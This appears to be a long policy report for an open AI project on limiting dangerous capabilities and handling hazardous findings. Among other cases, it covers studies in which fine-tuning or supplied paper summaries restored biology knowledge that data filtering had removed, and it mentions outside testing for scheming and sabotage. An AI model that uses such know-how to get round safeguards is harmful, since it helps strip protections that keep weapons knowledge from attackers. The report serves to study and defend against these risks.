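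In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers were mainly from EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, and Britain's AI Security Institute. They first used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 relevant documents. The strict version of the filter removed every training document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the suspect documents in the last phase of training and put harmless ones back. The two-stage method added less than 1% to the computation.

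The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and some without. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, when guessing should score 25%. So the researchers removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering had not reduced their general abilities.

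Next the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added in post-training. Those safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps.

That is a strong result for an open model, but the attack took only 17 hours on two chips, or about $140 at the $4 per chip-hour used earlier. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would struggle more to find good training material, since the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to create. They therefore published their code and models but withheld the documents the filter removed.

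Marin would find it harder to keep such a collection private because its data sources and processing code are public. Anyone could run a published filter and keep what it rejects. The documents are already online, so an attacker would gain only the sorting. A crude word list would produce a large set of mostly harmless biology documents, but an accurate classifier would be much more useful to the attacker. Marin could publish the word list, the share of documents removed and the error rates, and share the classifier only with trusted reviewers. Outsiders would still know more than they do about most company filters. O'Brien and colleagues found that the companies that mentioned filtering for harmful content did not say precisely what they had removed or how well the filtering worked.

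The filter failed when the researchers supplied the missing knowledge. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the filtered models the relevant summary with each question. The models answered well, so an agent with a search tool could probably get round the filter. Adding *circuit breaking*, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with supplied summaries. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text can also read it without a model. This is less reassuring when an agent can collect and combine hundreds of papers than when someone supplies a single summary.

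### Later evidence on filtering

Anthropic got a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant loss of other abilities. The unfiltered model knew little to begin with, so the result is hard to apply to stronger models. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

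Filtering did much worse in a biological model. Evo 2 learns from DNA sequences rather than text, and its developers left out viruses that infect humans. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a set of tests called BioRiskEval, which Wei, Siegel, Henderson and their colleagues applied to the seven-billion-parameter version. They fine-tuned it on related viruses, and within 50 steps it could predict sequences from the excluded viruses about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. This took less than an hour on one chip.

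Some of the knowledge had remained in the model despite the filter. The researchers trained a simple program to predict the effects of mutations from the model's internal signals, and it did about as well as it would have with an unfiltered model. But neither model yields good predictions yet. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Evo 2's predictions scored about 0.2, which Wei and colleagues consider far too unreliable for an attacker to use.

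The results probably differ because of what the models had to learn. A laboratory method may appear in only a few documents, so removing them leaves a real gap. Viruses resemble their relatives, so a model can infer a missing one from the rest. Hacking may be closer to the virus case, since it draws on ordinary programming skill that nobody would want to remove. Open Athena has an interest in this because its MarinDNA project built a DNA model that it considers competitive with a much larger version of Evo 2.

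### What a small project could afford

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the leaders. The developer chooses cheap public benchmarks, sets a maximum score for each, and names the person responsible for running them. As long as a model scores below every maximum and has had no special training on chemical or biological data, the developer can treat it as safe from catastrophic misuse. MarinDNA would need separate treatment because it is trained specifically on biological data.

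The template lists scores by leading models as a guide to setting the limits. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model would have been well below them:

| Test | Marin 32B | GPT-4o, as listed by METR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.7% | 85.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.7% | 91.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 15.3% | 76.6% |

The comparison is rough, because the developers used different prompts and Marin had not yet post-trained its model. For biological weapons, the template suggests a multiple-choice test on laboratory procedures, on which human experts score 79% and the best model listed scored 73.1%. These figures date from 2024, so a project adopting the template now should choose harder tests. Public benchmarks are good enough for this first check, since leaked questions will usually raise the score and prompt a closer look. Marin's accident with GSM8K is a reason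 to try each test in more than one format.

Once a model passes any of the limits, METR's template requires much more expensive evaluations and a review of the results by an outside organisation. The developer repeats the evaluations every six months and whenever it trains a model with four times as much *effective compute*, meaning computation adjusted for better methods. Marin's 535-billion-parameter run used about twice as much raw computation as the 32-billion-parameter one. If the larger run's methods were ten times as efficient, as Snowball's result suggests, its effective compute was about twenty times as high.

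An open project can't follow the template if its model turns out to be dangerous. If a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, the developer must protect the weights against theft by most criminal groups, and must halt development if it can't confirm that protection within four weeks. A project that publishes its checkpoints would have to stop publishing them before its model became capable of giving such help.

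Thinking Machines, a company with more money, describes a more thorough assessment in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Before releasing the weights of its Inkling models in 2026, it ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. None of them found that Inkling would add meaningfully to the risk from open models already available.

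The company also fine-tuned copies of the models to comply with harmful requests, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. The altered copies were no more capable on weapons and hacking tests than existing open models. The company's post gives these conclusions without the scores, so readers can't check how close the comparison was. The standard is also relative, so a new model can pass if it is no more dangerous than existing open models, even if those models are themselves becoming more dangerous. Thinking Machines says it will need a different approach as its models near the frontier, and plans to publish conditions for stopping.

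Marin could afford the computing for a similar study. By the usual rule of thumb, fine-tuning its largest model on 305 million tokens, the amount in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, would take:

6 × 23 billion × 305 million ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

At the speed of the main run, that is about 22 chip-hours, or $90 to $220. The actual cost might be several times higher because small jobs use a large cluster inefficiently, and specialists' time would cost far more than the chips. Bringing out a model's full hacking ability might also require reinforcement learning.

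Marin would have to delay publishing the checkpoint so that the outside testers could have it first. The fine-tuned copy would have to stay private permanently. Marin's standard tools publish results as they go, so the team should run this job on separate storage, with automatic uploads switched off.

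## Who is told first when a dangerous capability is found?

Marin's software publishes test scores automatically, so if a model seemed able to help someone make a biological weapon, everyone following the run would find out when the team did. Some followers would already have the checkpoint, and the project's public pages would show how the tester got the result. People with bad intentions would also learn from a public warning where to look.

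An *information hazard* is true information whose spread can enable harm. Here it has up to three parts: the finding that the model has a dangerous capability, the method that elicited it, and the checkpoint. A private company can announce the finding and withhold the rest, as OpenAI did with Astra. A public project may have released the checkpoint before anyone tested it. But most people who downloaded it won't know what it can do, so the finding and the method may still be worth withholding for a while.

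### Why there is no patch

Maintainers of ordinary software can keep a flaw secret under an embargo, an agreed period of silence, until they have repaired it, but an open AI project can't repair the copies of its model that people already have.

The remedy therefore has to come from somewhere else, and the people who most need an early warning are often outside the project. Who they are depends on the danger. If a model can find flaws in a web browser, the browser's developers can fix them. If it can redesign toxins, companies that make DNA to order can improve the software that screens their customers' requests. If it gives novices good advice on laboratory work, there may be no quick remedy.

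### Three tiers for biological test results

The AI industry has a scheme for deciding who should see what. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out the early thinking of the forum's members, who are leading AI developers. It sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers. An open project would publish much of what the scheme keeps from the public:

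| Tier | Who should receive it | Examples | What an open project publishes by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | The research question, general methods, a harmless sample question, the main findings and their limitations | All of it |
| 2 | Trusted researchers, government agencies and other developers | A detailed account of how an attacker might use the model; the fine-tuning or tools that brought out its full ability | Most of it, because test code, settings and discussions are public |
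| 3 | Those responsible for safeguards, such as the developer | A specific way to get hazardous output from a specific model; data that improved its biology scores; private test sets | The training data, and any weakness that someone reports on a public page |

Experts disagreed about some of these placements. Many wanted developers to publish how they brought out a model's abilities, since others can't reproduce a result without knowing that. The Frontier Model Forum put this information in the second tier for lack of consensus, but suggested that a public report could give the number of hours the testers spent.

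Eight of the 18 kinds of information can change tier depending on the test results. For example, a sample question that is harmless when the model gets it wrong may become hazardous if the model answers it well. Somebody therefore has to look at the results before deciding who else may see them, so an open project would have to run these tests privately and publish afterwards.

The scheme also gives conflicting advice on whether to name a dangerous model that is already public. One passage recommends naming it so that outside security experts can help, while another recommends silence if the results reveal a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. An open project would probably do best to name the model privately to people who can help, then publicly once they have had time to act.

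Information in the third tier can spread more widely once the developer has patched the weakness, or after a set time such as 12 months. Only the time limit can apply to an open model. A year is arbitrary, though, and it would be better to release the information when defenders are ready.

### What a public report should contain

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test concerns, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people or other models performed, and what the results mean. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

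Under one criterion, testers state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores beforehand. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a test of solving laboratory problems on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower very probably lacks expert skill. A higher score calls for further tests, but it is only minor evidence of danger because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work.

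Marin would easily meet some of the criteria, because its public records already identify the exact model version and show how the team ran each test. It would have more trouble with the criteria on the threat, the human comparison and the interpretation, which its logs don't cover. One criterion concerns how much time the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and a project that uploads checkpoints before testing them allows none.

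The standard lets developers withhold some sensitive details. A developer can black out the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps in a sample question, as long as readers can still judge how hard the question is. It can leave out other sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes a statement from that body. McCaslin and colleagues don't deduct points for this.

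An open project could use the same arrangement, which would give its supporters someone besides the project to trust. But a high mark shows only that the report is informative, so a report on a dangerous model could earn full marks, as could an honest account of a poor test.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists had a similar argument over the H5N1 bird flu virus. It had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people. By the autumn of 2011, two teams had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had submitted his to *Nature*.

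The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Its members deliberated for five and a half weeks, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let a reader make the virus. Researchers who needed those details would get them privately.

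Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths* that the board's decision was unanimous and that the journals agreed to it. But *Science* insisted that the government first produce a "written, transparent plan" for getting the details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They later extended it, and 40 scientists ended it with a letter on 23 January 2013, according to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). Researchers who depended on US government money still had to wait for new funding rules, as WGBH's *Scientists Put an End to Moratorium on Bird Flu Research* (2013) explains.

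Meanwhile the plan to redact the papers had collapsed. In February 2012, after a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some corrections.

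NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the arguments on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone make a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne in the near future. Knowing the mutations might help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in animals. The majority also feared that other countries would cooperate less on preparing for a pandemic if the United States appeared to withhold useful information.

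The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could be misused directly, because his altered virus seemed as harmful as the strain it came from. They doubted that health agencies could detect such a strain before it spread. They also worried that looking for these mutations would draw attention away from more important ones in nature.

Outside the board, Kawaoka argued that the danger already existed. Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* reported his remarks that the ferret strain had needed only nine mutations and that two of them were circulating in wild viruses. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, told Holtcamp that the experiments should never have taken place and that researchers could not be trusted to regulate themselves.

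*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Both included the methods and the mutations.

### Why redaction failed

The board members had changed their minds partly because of new evidence. One of the authors had explained that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. Ken Berns, a board member, also gave Holtcamp a practical reason: "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them and no agency was willing to run one.

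At the March meeting, four months after the board had recommended redaction, officials told it that they were still looking for a secure way to share the redacted details. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), written the previous November, had left the design of such a system to later discussion. Redaction failed because nobody had arranged who would hold the details and who could ask for them, so nobody ever tested whether it would have kept them from the wrong people.

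The two journals could hold unpublished papers for months while the experts argued. Unless an open AI project delays releasing its checkpoints, it might have only hours before somebody else runs the same test, so it has to make its arrangements before the run starts.

The November report also describes four features of a result that may justify restricting it:

- It could cause substantial harm.
- The harm could happen soon.
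- Countermeasures are missing, scarce or weak.
- Misusing it would take little extra information and no rare skills or materials.

Any one of the four features may be serious enough to decide the matter. The report suggests waiting, in some cases, until countermeasures are widely available, which suits an open model better than waiting for a patch. The fourth feature deserves particular attention because a capable model can supply much of the skill that an attacker lacks.

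### A secret that people did manage to keep

In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft used AI tools to redesign the deadly poison ricin on a computer, changing the protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape and the parts that make it toxic. DNA companies' screening software missed many of the redesigned versions. The researchers worked confidentially with the companies and biosecurity specialists for ten months to improve the software, and published their findings in *Science* in October 2025, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

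A nonprofit called the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science holds the sensitive data and code that were left out of the published work. Researchers who want access must give their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of experts reviews each request. Those it approves sign agreements that include a duty of confidentiality. The plan allows material to be released once the risk has fallen, and another organisation to take over if the nonprofit closes. Microsoft provided a permanent endowment to pay for the arrangement.

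This is Microsoft's own account of its success, and the team had two advantages that an AI project may lack. A fairly small group of companies could fix the problem, and the team controlled its own results. But it also had an institution that was willing to hold the material and could afford to, which the H5N1 board never found.

Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that the team could include anyone who had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because they were already close enough to the problem. An open project could use a similar rule for experienced contributors who have the checkpoint and know how to test it. It would still have to exclude skilled people it had reason to distrust.

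### The first thirty days

Suppose a volunteer finds that a public checkpoint can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The project has a safety officer who can halt the run, a panel that decides when to resume, and a contact at a government institute. It might proceed like this:

| Time | Who learns of it | What the project holds back | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The safety officer and a deputy; engineers learn only that they must stop the run and all uploads | The result, the subject, the prompts and any new checkpoints | A notice that the run has stopped for a safety review, with the time of the next notice |
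| Day 1 | A second tester, the panel and the government institute; if the result holds up, also the hosting site and the people who can protect others | The subject, the prompts and the model's answers | Whether the halt continues, who is responsible, and a fingerprint of the private report |
| Day 7 | Developers of similar models or of models built on the checkpoint, and a few more specialists | The prompts, the answers and the details of the threat | The overall level of risk and, if the institute agrees, the general subject |
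| Day 30 | Approved researchers who apply for access | Prompts and answers that would still help an attacker | A report that follows STREAM, the institute's statement, the panel's decision and a list of what remains secret |

If the second tester can't reproduce the result, the project can publish the whole episode, except any hazardous questions, on day 1, and the panel can vote to resume the run. If the first result looks clear and severe, the safety officer should call the institute within the hour.

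The group grows slowly because every additional person might leak the secret. If each has an independent 1% chance of doing so within a month, the chance of at least one leak is:

10 people: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

100 people: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Telling too few people is also dangerous. On the first day, a DNA company's security staff may be more useful than another ten of the project's engineers. If the dangerous capability is hacking, the maintainers of the software at risk should be the first outsiders to hear.

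The volunteer might post the result on Discord instead of following the procedure. The project could move the technical details to a private channel, but people would already have copied them. It should call the institute at once and warn defenders the same day, since attackers may already be reading the details. To make a public post less likely, the project needs a private address for reports that every newcomer can find easily.

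### Who accepts such reports

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart are the obvious places to call. The American body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2026, and NIST now calls it CAISSI. In May it had agreements to test unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). It also has experience with models that anyone can download, having assessed Chinese open-weight models including DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2.

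Official US arrangements fit open projects poorly. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it. The scheme covers hacking but not biological capabilities. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in August the scheme exempted open-weight models, though officials were considering whether to include them. The order also set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, which could be useful if a model started finding them in large numbers.

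Government and industry have no established way to share information about biological findings, Hersman writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum fill part of the gap through voluntary exchanges, but neither can handle highly classified intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a clearinghouse through which developers could warn government agencies and other companies early. Two years later, Hersman was still calling for a permanent centre to do similar work.

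She also notes that export-control laws restrict sharing information that could help someone make a weapon, so a developer that passes on a finding may face penalties, and saying nothing can be safer. A project with volunteers in many countries should take legal advice before it has anything to report.

Open developers may also fear that a report will lead to a shutdown order. The government forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June, and Hersman thinks this damaged trust. She proposes rules against using shared information to punish people who share it in good faith. Until such rules exist, before the run starts, a project could ask the institute what it would do with a report and which other agencies would see it.

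### Does a private channel betray open development?

Some contributors will think that telling only a few people why a run has stopped breaks the project's promise to show them everything, which they relied on when they gave their time. A team could also abuse a private reporting channel to hide an embarrassing mistake, such as a contaminated test, by calling it a hazard. Even a secret meant to be temporary can easily become permanent if nobody has to justify keeping it.

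The project can address much of this with a public log of its decisions to withhold information. Each entry would record who made the decision, which outside body has seen the information and when the decision expires. It would also include a fingerprint of the withheld report, like the one for a hidden test, so that nobody could change the report unnoticed.

An early entry should leave out the subject and the model, because an entry like "Biology result withheld for Friday's checkpoint" would send curious people to that checkpoint. A later entry can add these details once the risk is low enough.

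The panel should have to decide by the expiry date whether to release the material. Release should not be automatic, because the people responsible might forget the date. To keep the secret longer, the panel should have to publish a new entry with a new date and the outside body's agreement. If it misses the date, the outside body should review the material and announce what happens next.

Contributors would still have to trust somebody, since they can't tell from a log whether a secret is worth keeping. But they would know that the secret exists and whom to ask about it. People who follow a private company often know neither. Before the run begins, contributors could also vote on the log's rules, and anyone who found them unacceptable could decline to take part.

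## How are incidents handled when the records are public?

Open-source developers already keep some information secret temporarily. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, publish their code and do most of their work on public mailing lists. But when someone reports a serious security flaw, a small group usually discusses it in private until a fix is ready.

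### Two private lists for Linux

The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* reserves private treatment for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit and threaten many users. Developers handle other bugs in public, because a closed group is less likely to find the best fix and may overlook a legitimate use of the software. A private report goes through four steps:

1. The finder emails the maintainers of the affected code, often with a copy to the kernel security team, a private list of security officers.
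2. They develop a fix and may bring in other people they trust.
3. Once the fix is ready, they normally release it at once. The finder or an affected company can ask for a delay of up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only to test the fix and coordinate a large rollout.
4. The developers publish the fix. They keep the report, the discussion and any attack code confidential permanently, unless the finder agrees to release them.

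Most people get Linux from a distributor such as Debian or Red Hat, which has to build and test its own update. Distributors can get early warning through a second private list, described in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. Twenty Linux distributors belong to it, and a wider version adds four other systems, including FreeBSD.

A distributor that wants to join the private list needs users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. A current member, or a long-standing participant in the related public list, has to vouch for it, and people discuss each application in public. Members are also expected to share the work. Amazon, for example, watches for leaks, and Gentoo reminds people who found a flaw when they are late in publishing it.

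| | Kernel security team | Distributors' list |
|---|---|---|
| When the clock starts | When a fix is ready | When the first message arrives |
| Longest embargo | 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases | 14 days, preferably under 7 |
| What must become public | The fix | Enough detail for outsiders to fix the flaw too |
| What may stay private | Everything else, permanently | Attack code, preferably for no more than 30 days |

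Because the deadlines differ, the kernel team advises people who find a flaw not to write to the distributors until the maintainers have accepted a fix. Otherwise the 14 days could run out while the developers were still working on it.

Members may tell colleagues only what they need to know to protect their users. Anyone who leaks information must immediately tell the finder and the list, then investigate how the leak happened.

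The 14-day limit is somewhat flexible in practice. Openwall recorded 44 embargoes from January to July 2025, which lasted just over seven days on average. But in five of those seven months, the longest embargo ran past the limit, and one lasted 20 days. Openwall also reports that an embargo in early 2026 on flaws in AppArmor, a Linux security component, overran by about three and a half hours while people waited for the fixes to reach the main code.

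An open AI project could copy the public debate about whom to admit. It would also need a disclosure deadline that runs from the first report, as on the distributors' list. The kernel's deadline runs from when a fix is ready, so it would never start for a dangerous checkpoint, which has no fix.

### The 2026 rule for flaws found by AI

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed that the kernel's developers treat any security bug found by AI as public. Tarreau (2026) replied in *Documentation*, a message to the developers' mailing list, that this would help the security team a lot, though he had reservations. By the middle of the month, Linux 7.1 included such a rule, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

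An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation allowed public reports of flaws that anyone could find with a common scanning tool. The new rule extends this to all flaws found with AI assistance, because the security team found that several researchers tended to report the same flaw, often on the same day. People who report these flaws must still withhold the *reproducer*, the code or instructions that trigger the bug. They say publicly that they have one, and maintainers can ask for it in private.

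In late November, a set of 14 changes for Linux 7.4 kept the policy of handling AI-found flaws in public and let developers abandon a report if its sender doesn't answer questions for seven days (Goodtech, *Linux 7.4*). The revised guide also has rules for first-time reporters (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). According to Rudra (2026) in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, the argument for dropping the embargo is that AI finds the same bugs so fast that secrecy only delays the fix.

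GNOME (2026), which makes a Linux desktop, called the kernel's policy "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers, who may feel pressure to fix flaws urgently. It cut its own disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from August onwards.

A simple calculation supports shorter embargoes. Suppose ten groups are scanning the same program, and each has an independent 5% chance of finding a particular flaw in any week. The chance that at least one finds it within a week is:

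1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Over two weeks the chance rises to 64%, and over ten weeks to more than 99%. In reality, groups that use the same AI models will tend to find the same flaws at about the same time, so discoveries will cluster.

The same reasoning applies to a dangerous capability in a public checkpoint. A project following the kernel's compromise would announce the finding but withhold the prompts that prove it. But the kernel's developers gain more from publicity than an AI project would, because a public bug report can attract someone who writes a better fix.

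### PHP2Shell

The two flaws known as PHP2Shell tested an embargo on a much larger scale. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In the more serious flaw, a request could use up PHP's memory allowance at a moment that left data half-finished, and PHP would later treat that data as valid. On one common type of server with default settings, an attacker could use this to run code without logging in.

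The main events come from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), except for the first attacks:

- In 2024 a developer saw early signs of the memory flaw while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Nobody knew how to exploit it.
- On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August.
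- On 17 October security companies saw the first attempted attacks, as Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports.
- On 20 October, at about 15:00 UTC, the flaws' CVE numbers, their identifiers in a public catalogue, began circulating online. The planned release was two days away.
- On 21 October PHP released its fixes early.

*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that Calif was auditing PHP through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. The same-day reports from Calif and OpenAI are an example of what the kernel's security team had described.

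The delay after 2024 came from PHP's own decision process. The security team worked by consensus and had several possible fixes. Some would have broken existing software, and others would have required changes to many outside extensions. Work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation now calls this a "structural failure", and the team is moving towards majority decisions. An AI project whose safety panel had to agree unanimously on a response could be delayed in the same way.

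### What the leak did to the embargo

The secret seems to have held for ten weeks before the leak. During that time, the PHP Foundation and its partners worked to get fixes to the largest web hosts, to protect many sites before attackers could study the public patch. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks this private coordination probably prevented many break-ins.

The leak then forced everybody to act at once. Attackers could use AI models to search PHP's public code, so even a hint was dangerous. Many sites went offline before the fixes arrived. Companies and governments took down hundreds of sites on 21 October, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that warnings filled the news and social media as organisations around the world scrambled to respond.

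*PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that demonstrations of the attack were already appearing when the patches came out. In late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attempts had since increased sharply, but that the expected wave of successful attacks hadn't followed in the first days. Whittaker attributes this partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit, and warns that many servers still lacked the fixes.

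Irei asks whether the alarm was an overreaction. The lack of mass attacks doesn't settle this, since the early fixes and site closures may have helped prevent them. Closing a site for an afternoon does modest harm compared with losing its users' data, though even an afternoon's closure may be serious for a government service.

The attempts of 17 October matter more for judging the embargo than the leak does. They came three days before the CVE numbers circulated, so the public leak can't explain them. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. In either case, attackers already knew about the flaws while the people keeping the secret thought they didn't. A project keeping a secret should therefore look for signs that outsiders know it, as well as relying on its members to report leaks.

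PHP could respond within a day because its fixes were nearly ready. An AI project can also prepare by writing the public warning, the messages to defenders and the request to the hosting site on the first day, so that they are ready to send if the news leaks the next day.

A team also needs a way to separate urgent findings from the rest. *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reports that PHP decided a third, related flaw could wait for a routine release because it required "a very unlikely combination" of settings. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November researchers described another flaw that reopened a similar route to attack. One emergency often leads researchers to look for related flaws, so a team should expect to use its procedure again soon.

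### The abuse images linked in LAION-5B

LAION, a German nonprofit, published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to web images, with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

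About one entry in 1.8 million was suspect, too few to notice by browsing. Thiel mainly used software that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and child-protection organisations with the legal authority to examine such material checked the results. He could do this because the dataset was public. A company that trains on a private dataset may have the same problem, and no outsider could find it.

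LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later, in August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with lists from child-protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. These included the 1,008 links that outside organisations had already confirmed. Many of the 2,236 probably no longer worked, so fewer still led to abuse images.

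LAION could not publish a list of the links it removed, because the list would have been a guide to abuse images. Anyone with the old version of the dataset could still try to make that list by comparing the two versions, so LAION also removed a much larger number of harmless links. People who held old copies could then delete everything missing from the new version without learning which entries were illegal.

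LAION asked laboratories to switch to the cleaned version of the dataset, but it couldn't make them do so or delete the copies on their machines. Anyone who had downloaded the actual images might also have been holding illegal material without knowing it.

The models were even harder to correct, because removing a link from a dataset doesn't remove what a model has learned from the image. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. The company Runway, which had published that version on Hugging Face, removed it in August 2024, but other people's copies and modified versions remained available.

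A project can make such a clean-up easier by recording which models it trained on which data. Marin already publishes much of this information. If it had to withdraw a dataset, its maintainers could use these records to find the affected runs, although they would still have to search for models that outsiders had trained on the data.

### Why a person may need confidentiality when the facts don't

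The secret in these cases was a dangerous fact, but sometimes the facts can be public and the person who reports them needs protection. A public log can show that on-call staff let a run continue, as they did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion, but it may not show why the warning looked harmless to them. The staff can explain that best, but they may also have the most to lose by doing so.

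Aviation has dealt with this since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance to descend, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake weeks earlier, but the warning didn't reach the pilots who crashed. The FAA first set up its own reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports.

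A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Safety analysts read it and may phone the sender with questions. They then send back the part of the form that has the sender's name on it, and remove other identifying details before adding the account to a public database. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or the manufacturer without naming the source.

The sender also gets limited protection. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it generally won't impose a fine or suspension if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes aren't covered.

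The reports can't show how common a problem is, since people choose whether to send them. They are more useful for learning how a mistake happened, which is often what an engineer needs to know to prevent the next one.

An open AI project would find it hard to copy this alone. Marin has ten full-time staff, and its public records often show who started a job or changed the code, so removing the name from a report would hide very little. A shared service for many projects could wait until it had several similar reports, then publish their common cause. It could also take reports from employees of private companies, whose mistakes may be similar.

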